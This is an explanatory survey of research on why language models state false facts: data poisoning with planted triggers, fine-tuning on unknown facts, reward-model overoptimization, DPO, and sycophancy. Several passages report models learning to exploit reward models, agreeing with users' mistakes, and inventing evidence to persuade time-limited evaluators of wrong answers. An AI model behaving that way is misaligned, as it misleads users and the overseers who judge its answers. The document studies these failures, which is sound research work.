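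Larger models usually train on more text, so one might expect a fixed number of false documents to matter less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested a related idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a trigger phrase in the training data so that a model would write gibberish after seeing it. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter.

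The trigger worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share. Halving or doubling the ordinary text for the two smaller sizes made little difference. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

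A planted trigger differs from an ordinary false claim, however, because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the rest of the training text does not contradict what the model learns about it. With a false claim about a common medicine, accurate pages on the subject counteract the error. If a model matched the frequencies in its text, 250 false pages would give the claim a probability of 25% alongside 750 accurate pages, but only 0.1% alongside 250,000.

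More training text should therefore dilute a false claim only if it adds accurate pages about the same subject. If few people write about that subject, trillions of extra tokens about other things would not help. Model size has no fixed effect in this simple calculation, although a small model might not retain a rare claim that a larger one would learn.

The trigger results also have limits. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger. They did not test whether triggers planted in pre-training survive realistic fine-tuning and preference training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models have.

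False medical facts in a model can be hard to notice. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* edited 1.1% of a model's parameters and tested 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. The model repeated the false information but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so an ordinary medical benchmark could easily miss the problem. The experiment edited parameters instead of adding false text to the training data, so it does not estimate how many false documents would have the same effect.

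## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even if every answer in the training set is true. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions about people's birthdays, including a village schoolteacher's birthday that never appeared in its pre-training text. The model may eventually learn her birthday, but then start to get other people's birthdays wrong, including some it used to get right.

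### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used factual questions of 12 kinds, such as where a place is. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

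| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The model may have stored some of the Unknown facts, but it answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly, even after fine-tuning on other facts.

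The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The test questions covered facts outside these sets, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in pre-training. Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose.

This could have happened just because there were fewer Known examples (the other three categories combined) to learn from. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference if they stopped training when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown examples did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew as the share of Unknown examples increased.

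### Why stopping early avoids the damage

The harm came late because the model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. When development accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. A likely reason for the slower learning is that fine-tuning has to create a link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, while for a familiar question it only has to strengthen the link formed in pre-training.

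Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of Known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half of the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The pattern also held for seven kinds of question not used in fine-tuning, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

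The model overfit, reaching 100% accuracy on the training examples while its accuracy on other questions fell. Overfitting was most severe when every training example was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. The model had answered these questions correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning, so missing evidence cannot explain the new errors.

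Early stopping works mainly by leaving the new facts unlearned, so, like removing Unknown examples, it is of little use to developers who want the model to learn them. Keeping only the best-known facts isn't ideal either, because training on MaybeKnown examples gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones. Most of the gain was on MaybeKnown test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning can help a model recall facts it doesn't know well.

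### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

The researchers also tried keeping the Unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". With a training set that was half Unknown, the results as shares of all test questions were:

| Answers given for Unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
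| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The change cut false answers by more than half, but the model also abstained on some questions it would otherwise have got right. Accuracy on the questions it did answer no longer fell with longer training and stayed at 61.8%.

These results come from one model and short factual questions, but they have influenced practice. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pre-training.

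### How models learn facts and lose them

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the same problem from the start of training. They trained small transformers, usually with 44 million parameters outside the token table, on biographies of invented people. They adapted the biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's and tested the models with wording they had not seen for that person. The models learned in three stages:

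1. They learned how common each birthplace, employer and so on was across the whole population. Their loss fell to the lowest level possible without knowing anything about individuals, which for a birthday is about 8.5 bits.
2. The loss then stayed at that level for a time roughly proportional to the number of people. Meanwhile, the models' attention layers, which pass information between tokens, learned to use the person's name when predicting a fact. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this stage, the plateau disappeared.
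3. They learned facts about individuals.

As the third stage began, the models also became overconfident about people they had never seen, and their loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge level. For example, a model that gives an unseen person's true birthday a probability of 1 in 2,000 has a loss of 11 bits, higher than if it had spread its probability evenly. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those they had seen, so low confidence could help flag some of these errors.

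Pre-training usually produces roughly calibrated models, but only for text like the training text. Here every biography was about someone from a fixed population, so once a model had learned them all, nothing in training penalised confident predictions about people outside that population. Ordinary pre-training text keeps introducing new names, which may limit this overconfidence.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the people it was originally trained on collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause this collapse. In one run, accuracy on 120,000 rarely seen people rose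 from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the researchers suspected the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. A tiny network with no attention layers behaved the same way when they trained it on random input-output pairs. This suggests that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, but it doesn't explain why.

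A model can also lose facts it learned in fine-tuning. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy on facts from one round of fine-tuning typically drops sharply after the next round.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. In a 2023 lecture, the AI researcher John Schulman argued that a model trained to give facts it doesn't know learns to make things up. If so, training on Unknown facts should do similar damage whatever names the facts contain.

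Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found evidence that models learn to guess from unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. When a model cannot link a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar training examples. The researchers call this a "blind guess" and expected models to answer unfamiliar questions the same way after fine-tuning.

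Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model's predictions came closer to an even split between B and C.

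Kang and colleagues also used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data, and the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions instead, abstention did not depend on familiarity. The choice of questions given that answer, not just their number, therefore affected when the model learned to abstain.

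Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Models scored 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, they guessed if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained if it scored 0. When abstaining scores 0, guessing has a positive expected score only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

These experiments explain what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but they don't directly explain why a model forgets an answer it knew before fine-tuning.

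A second explanation is that the model runs out of capacity, so new facts displace old ones. If so, the damage should spread across everything the model has stored and grow with the number of new facts, regardless of what the names in them look like. Capacity is an unlikely cause in Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment. If the facts about each of the 64,000 people took about 50 bits to store, the total would be about 3 million bits, and a model with 44 million parameters could hold far more with enough training.

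The third explanation is interference. If a model represents two names in similar ways, changing what it stores about one may also change its answer about the other. Forgetting should then be most common for facts about names that resemble the new ones.

### Place names and random identifiers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which is narrower than this report's definition.

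They first repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

In the main test, the researchers asked only which country a place is in. They made up place names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for comparison. They assigned each place a real country at random and trained separate models on sets of between a thousand and a million of these facts. The models learned all the new facts in every case.

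Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but with random identifiers it fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many facts there were. Replacing the countries with made-up names or random labels made little difference, so the similarity of the place names mattered much more than the answers.

The researchers then replaced one or two parts of each name-like place with random tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

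| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against capacity as the main cause, because the model must store about the same amount of information for both kinds of name. A million identifiers and their countries contain roughly 20 million bits, less than 1% of what a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

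The evidence against learned guessing is weaker. A model trained on identifiers that look nothing like city names could learn to guess about unfamiliar places but not apply the habit to real cities. Training on names more like those of real cities might spread the habit further, which would also produce the graded result. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

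### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a vector k(x), called its key, and each country y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix W, the sum of u(country) × k(place)ᵀ over all stored facts. To find where a place is, the model calculates a score for each country,

score(y) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

and picks the highest. Training on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece adds to W, which changes the scores for other places too. For Milan, the change in the score for Greece is

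change = learning rate × effect on Greece × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is large, learning about Bergadena also raises the score for Greece when someone asks about Milan. Enough such changes can raise the score for Greece above the score for Italy.

With many new facts, the changes partly cancel out, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of facts:

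interference ∝ learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap / number of dimensions)

A model is more likely to still recall a fact after fine-tuning if the correct answer started with a large lead over the alternatives. This fits the finding that accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

If the overlaps equalled the similarities in the table, the formula would predict about six times as much interference from a million random identifiers as from 10,000 name-like places. In the experiment, the identifiers caused less forgetting, at most 4 points compared with 10.3 for the places. This may be because the similarity scores include features common to all names that have little effect on recall. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting,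 but this comparison suggests that even the ranking depends on how one measures overlap.

Changes inside the model also support the interference explanation. While the model learned the question format, its representations of held-out places shifted by about 5%, regardless of which names it trained on. The shift then grew to about 11% when the model trained on name-like places, but the representations stabilised when it trained on random identifiers.

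### When similar questions spread the damage

Similar wording can also spread errors. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth years, death years, university subjects and universities of invented people. When they replaced all the training facts of one type with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half on average. For birth years, it fell from 55% to 25%. Accuracy on the other types fell only slightly.

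Unknown facts did less harm when the training set also contained known facts of the same type, but even a few did serious damage when they were the only examples of their type. The harm therefore depends on more than the overall share of Unknown examples, which Gekhman and colleagues varied.

Dang and colleagues then trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested them on variations that asked about known people. Accuracy fell by 17 points when a question had similar wording but a different meaning, and by 7 points when it had the same meaning but different wording.

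The researchers suggest that learning unknown facts reduces a model's attention to the name in a question. Penalising changes in the attention layers' output reduced the errors, which supports the idea that attention plays a role. However, on one set of real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues also found stable attention patterns in their smaller models, so weaker attention to names does not fully explain the errors.

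### Two ways to reduce forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they trained the model on Known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and then trained the original on both Known and Unknown facts with the loss

loss = usual loss + KL(frozen copy's predictions ‖ current predictions)

The second term is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and it penalises the model for drifting away from the copy. It can learn new answers, but has to keep its other predictions close to what they were. The second remedy was to train only the attention layers and leave the feed-forward layers unchanged. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

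| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in training set | 95.8% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented most forgetting because the model learned almost none of the new facts. Developers can use this method to teach a style or format, or self-distillation if they also want to add facts.

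Methods that restricted changes to the model's parameters instead of its predictions were much less effective, leaving held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. According to interference theory, this is because a general limit on parameter changes does not specifically protect the facts that overlap with new ones, whereas self-distillation directly limits changes in the scores of competing answers.

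The remedies also helped in a more realistic test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. With standard fine-tuning, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. However, accuracy was measured on only 229 questions, and standard fine-tuning lowered it by only 2.6 points from its starting level, or about six questions.

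Dang and colleagues found that a simpler remedy was to save some known facts for the end of training. When these facts made up 20% of the data, the model did nearly as well on the study's invented biographies as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts into the rest of the data worked less well.

None of this shows that fine-tuning erased the lost facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference may sometimes only block recall.

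### Whether larger models forget less

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding unknown facts lowered these models' scores by 11 to 12 points compared with training only on known facts, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 18. Self-distillation still worked, but training all the attention layers no longer prevented forgetting, so they had to restrict training to a single part of the attention mechanism. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and none had more than 8 billion parameters.

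Studies that measure forgetting by loss on pre-training text have found a clearer advantage for larger models. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. The increase in loss closely followed

increase = A × Dᵝ / [(1 + Bp) × N]ᵅ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pre-training text mixed in. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. For scientific papers, the formula implies that a model ten times larger has a first term about 5.5 times smaller. Making 1% of the mix pre-training text reduces that term about fourfold without changing the model's size.

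Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that capacity can still matter. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, mostly English, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same model trained on far less text could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models with equal pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less.

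This is consistent with the experiment with random identifiers, because learning a language takes far more capacity than storing a million short facts, and Marek and colleagues had deliberately filled their small model. Even so, model size mattered less than whether training preserved what the model had learned. A penalty for changing its predictions on pre-training text removed most of the forgetting, and using text generated by the model itself worked about as well.

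The advantage of size is less consistent in tests of practical abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on science questions and found the same trade-off at every size between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models forgot more in some. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study in which larger models forgot more.

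Larger models have another advantage, since they usually know more before fine-tuning begins. A fact that is Unknown to a small model may be HighlyKnown to a large one, so the same training set contains fewer harmful examples for the larger model. This could reduce hallucinations even if each new fact did the same damage to models of every size.

### Small models trained to imitate larger ones

Developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. The teacher's answers are likely to contain many facts that the student hasn't learned. If the student learns to copy the teacher's confident tone but not the facts, it may hallucinate more.

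*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) provides early support for this concern. It found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its fluent, confident style but were less factual than ChatGPT. Training on a broad range of its answers did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions, and sometimes lowered them.

Distillation can also reduce hallucination, depending on what the student copies. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) trained students on the probabilities that a teacher gave to possible next tokens, as well as the answer's words. Students with 350 million to 1 billion parameters did better on TruthfulQA and another question-answering test than models with ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers report similar gains for 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. A plausible reason is that the probabilities show when the teacher is uncertain. If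 the teacher gives 14 March a 40% chance and spreads the rest over other dates, the student can learn that uncertainty, which a single written date would not show.

Distillation helps only if the teacher's probabilities are reliable. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. Some students had picked up overconfidence that the teacher had learned from training on rewards. Giving the student more computation at inference did not help on questions that depended on missing facts.

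Distillation also seems to pass on reasoning more readily than facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied distillation between pre-training and fine-tuning, using a 1-billion-parameter student and teachers with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Distillation favoured reasoning at the expense of factual recall. The two larger teachers were better than the student at both, so the trade-off did not arise simply because these teachers lacked the facts. A modified method, Switch Distillation, improved both abilities over ordinary next-token training, including in a test with a 360-million-parameter student.

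## Fitting preference data and rewards

Unlike fine-tuning, which gives a model answers to copy, preference training only indicates which of two answers a judge preferred. It makes the model more truthful only if the judge, and the reward model trained on the judge's choices, can distinguish true answers from false ones.

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Ada Moreno, and it writes two. The short one correctly states that she is a marine biologist born on 14 March. The detailed one adds a doctorate, a prize and a book on sea urchins, all invented. A judge who has three minutes and no way to check the facts may well prefer the detailed one.

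### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers train a reward model on such comparisons by lowering the loss

loss = −log₂ P(preferred answer wins)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives both biographies the same score, the loss is 1 bit. If it scores the preferred biography two points higher, the loss is 0.18 bits. The loss falls by the same amount whether the preferred biography is true or false.

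Reinforcement learning then changes the answering model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence, here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), measures how far the answering model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

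starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the starting model writes the short biography 80% of the time and the detailed one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the detailed one one point higher. With β = 1, training raises the detailed biography's share to 40%. With β = 0.25, its share rises to 93%, and with no penalty it rises to 100%.

The penalty limits overfitting to the reward model's mistakes. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it trained on, which often come from the starting model, so its scores are more trustworthy when the model being trained stays close to that starting model. But the penalty applies equally to good changes. If the reward model had correctly favoured the short biography, a large β would have limited that improvement.

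### Weak reward models, exploited ones and mistaken judges

A model can learn to write the detailed biography because of any of these faults:

| Fault | Effect on the biographies | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reward model | It cannot recognise the invented prize, so it scores features such as fluency | Low accuracy on held-out comparisons |
| Exploited reward model | It scores most biographies sensibly but overrates those with many prizes, and training makes these common | Scores keep rising while true quality falls |
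| Mistaken judges | It correctly predicts that judges will prefer the detailed biography | Judges approve more answers, but no more are correct |

A weak reward model underfits the judges' choices. More parameters or more comparisons should help, because those choices contain information the model has not learned. Neither would correct the judges' mistakes, since a better reward model would reproduce their preferences more closely, including the mistaken ones, much as a well-fitted language model can reproduce a common misprint.

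Exploitation is harder to spot in advance. If the starting model almost never writes a biography with ten prizes, the reward model can misjudge such biographies with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary comparisons. These misjudgments matter only once the answering model starts writing such biographies.

A calculation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, helps to separate exploitation from simple weakness. Suppose the reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

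expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain in quality is real. With more noise, quality improves more slowly but never falls as the score rises. In experiments, quality does eventually fall, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

### How true quality rises and then falls

To measure this decline without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

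They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the answering model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. Taking the starting model's average gold score as zero and d as the square root of the KL divergence from that model, the curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

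The constants a and b depend on the reward model and have different values for each method. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap with a theory that treats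 the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting model as separate limits.

The size of the answering model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This suggests that a larger answering model does not necessarily exploit a reward model more, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

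The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the answering model moved from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The "true" quality in this experiment was only a score from another reward model, which might itself favour the detailed biography. The experiment therefore shows how a model can over-optimise a reward, but it doesn't measure how often the model's answers become false.

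### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best possible model expresses the reward through the answering model's own probabilities:

reward = β × ln(current probability / starting probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives

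loss = −log₂ σ(β × ln[P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)] − β × ln[P(rejected)/P₀(rejected)])

where P₀ is the starting probability and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can now train the answering model directly on the comparisons.

The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two biographies. Training can therefore lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely by a larger factor. The probability they lose may then go to answers that no judge has seen.

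Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As models moved further from their starting points, they won more comparisons at first and then fewer. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. When the penalty for moving away from the starting point was weak, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

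Unlike textbook overfitting, this happened without the usual warning signs. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had much relationship with how often its summaries won, so developers could not have relied on these measures to decide when to stop training.

The smallest model's performance declined almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had seen little effect from the size of the answering model, but in direct training the same model also has to represent the judges' preferences. A larger model may therefore benefit as a larger reward model does.

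### Agreement with mistaken users

Judges can favour false answers even without over-optimisation. One example is sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

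To see whether preference data encouraged models to agree with users, researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

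"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared true and false replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but the false reply still scored higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the bare correction's disadvantage therefore seems to have come from its lack of explanation. The false replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

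Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning with it increased others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Newer work also finds a smaller role for preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data therefore doesn't necessarily learn to favor flattery in general.

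The incentive for sycophancy may be stronger when models give personal advice. In an experiment by Cheng (2025), people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers as higher quality and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the relationship. Training on such ratings would reward agreement despite this effect.

### Wrong answers that persuade

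In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and human approval separately. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two options was right.

The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, and the other on judgements of similar question-answering arguments made without a time limit. Preference training raised approval by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points respectively, but barely changed how often the answers were correct.

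The model became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes by inventing evidence or quoting selectively. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after training with the general reward model. With the more specialised reward model, the share rose from 41% to 65%. Evaluators' overall error rate in that case reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Collecting the training judgements without a time limit did not prevent the problem.

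A similar programming experiment rewarded a model for passing only the two simplest tests of each program. Evaluators' approval rose by 14 points, again with little improvement in correctness. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models or more careful checking.

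A preference for length and detail can also produce false statements. If a model gets each detail in a biography right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a biography with ten details has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, weaker models relied more on length to satisfy the preference data. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation, which suggests that models also relied on other features.

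Replacing human judges with models does not necessarily remove this bias. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports a 2026 study of AI judges by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University. Changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of tests, and rewriting it as a comprehensive list did so in 39.4%. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer judges may reverse their choices less often.

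### Which weaknesses remain in 2026

Many of the older findings no longer describe typical models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. They found that 22 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened.

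Six of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the claim that models abandon correct answers when challenged. But models' tendency to praise work that the user likes had grown stronger. AI judges still favored longer answers, though less than before, and they favored their own answers more.

Queen and Zou also repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, although some other models still did. The study compared models by release date. Because newer models differ in size, data and every stage of training, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from better rewards.

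*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. Some of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training cannot be the sole cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

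Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing with the tested model for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested, including four commercial systems, gave in more often as conversations grew longer. Where the reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position when the final answer accepted the user's mistake, so storing more facts would not fix this kind of error.

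The rates vary widely with the model and the test. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that when users kept repeating a false statement, seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of responses. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement by 45%.

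### Rewards that separate abstention from error

Preference training can also make models more truthful, as InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA suggested. More recent methods reward truthfulness directly instead of relying on judges to recognise it.

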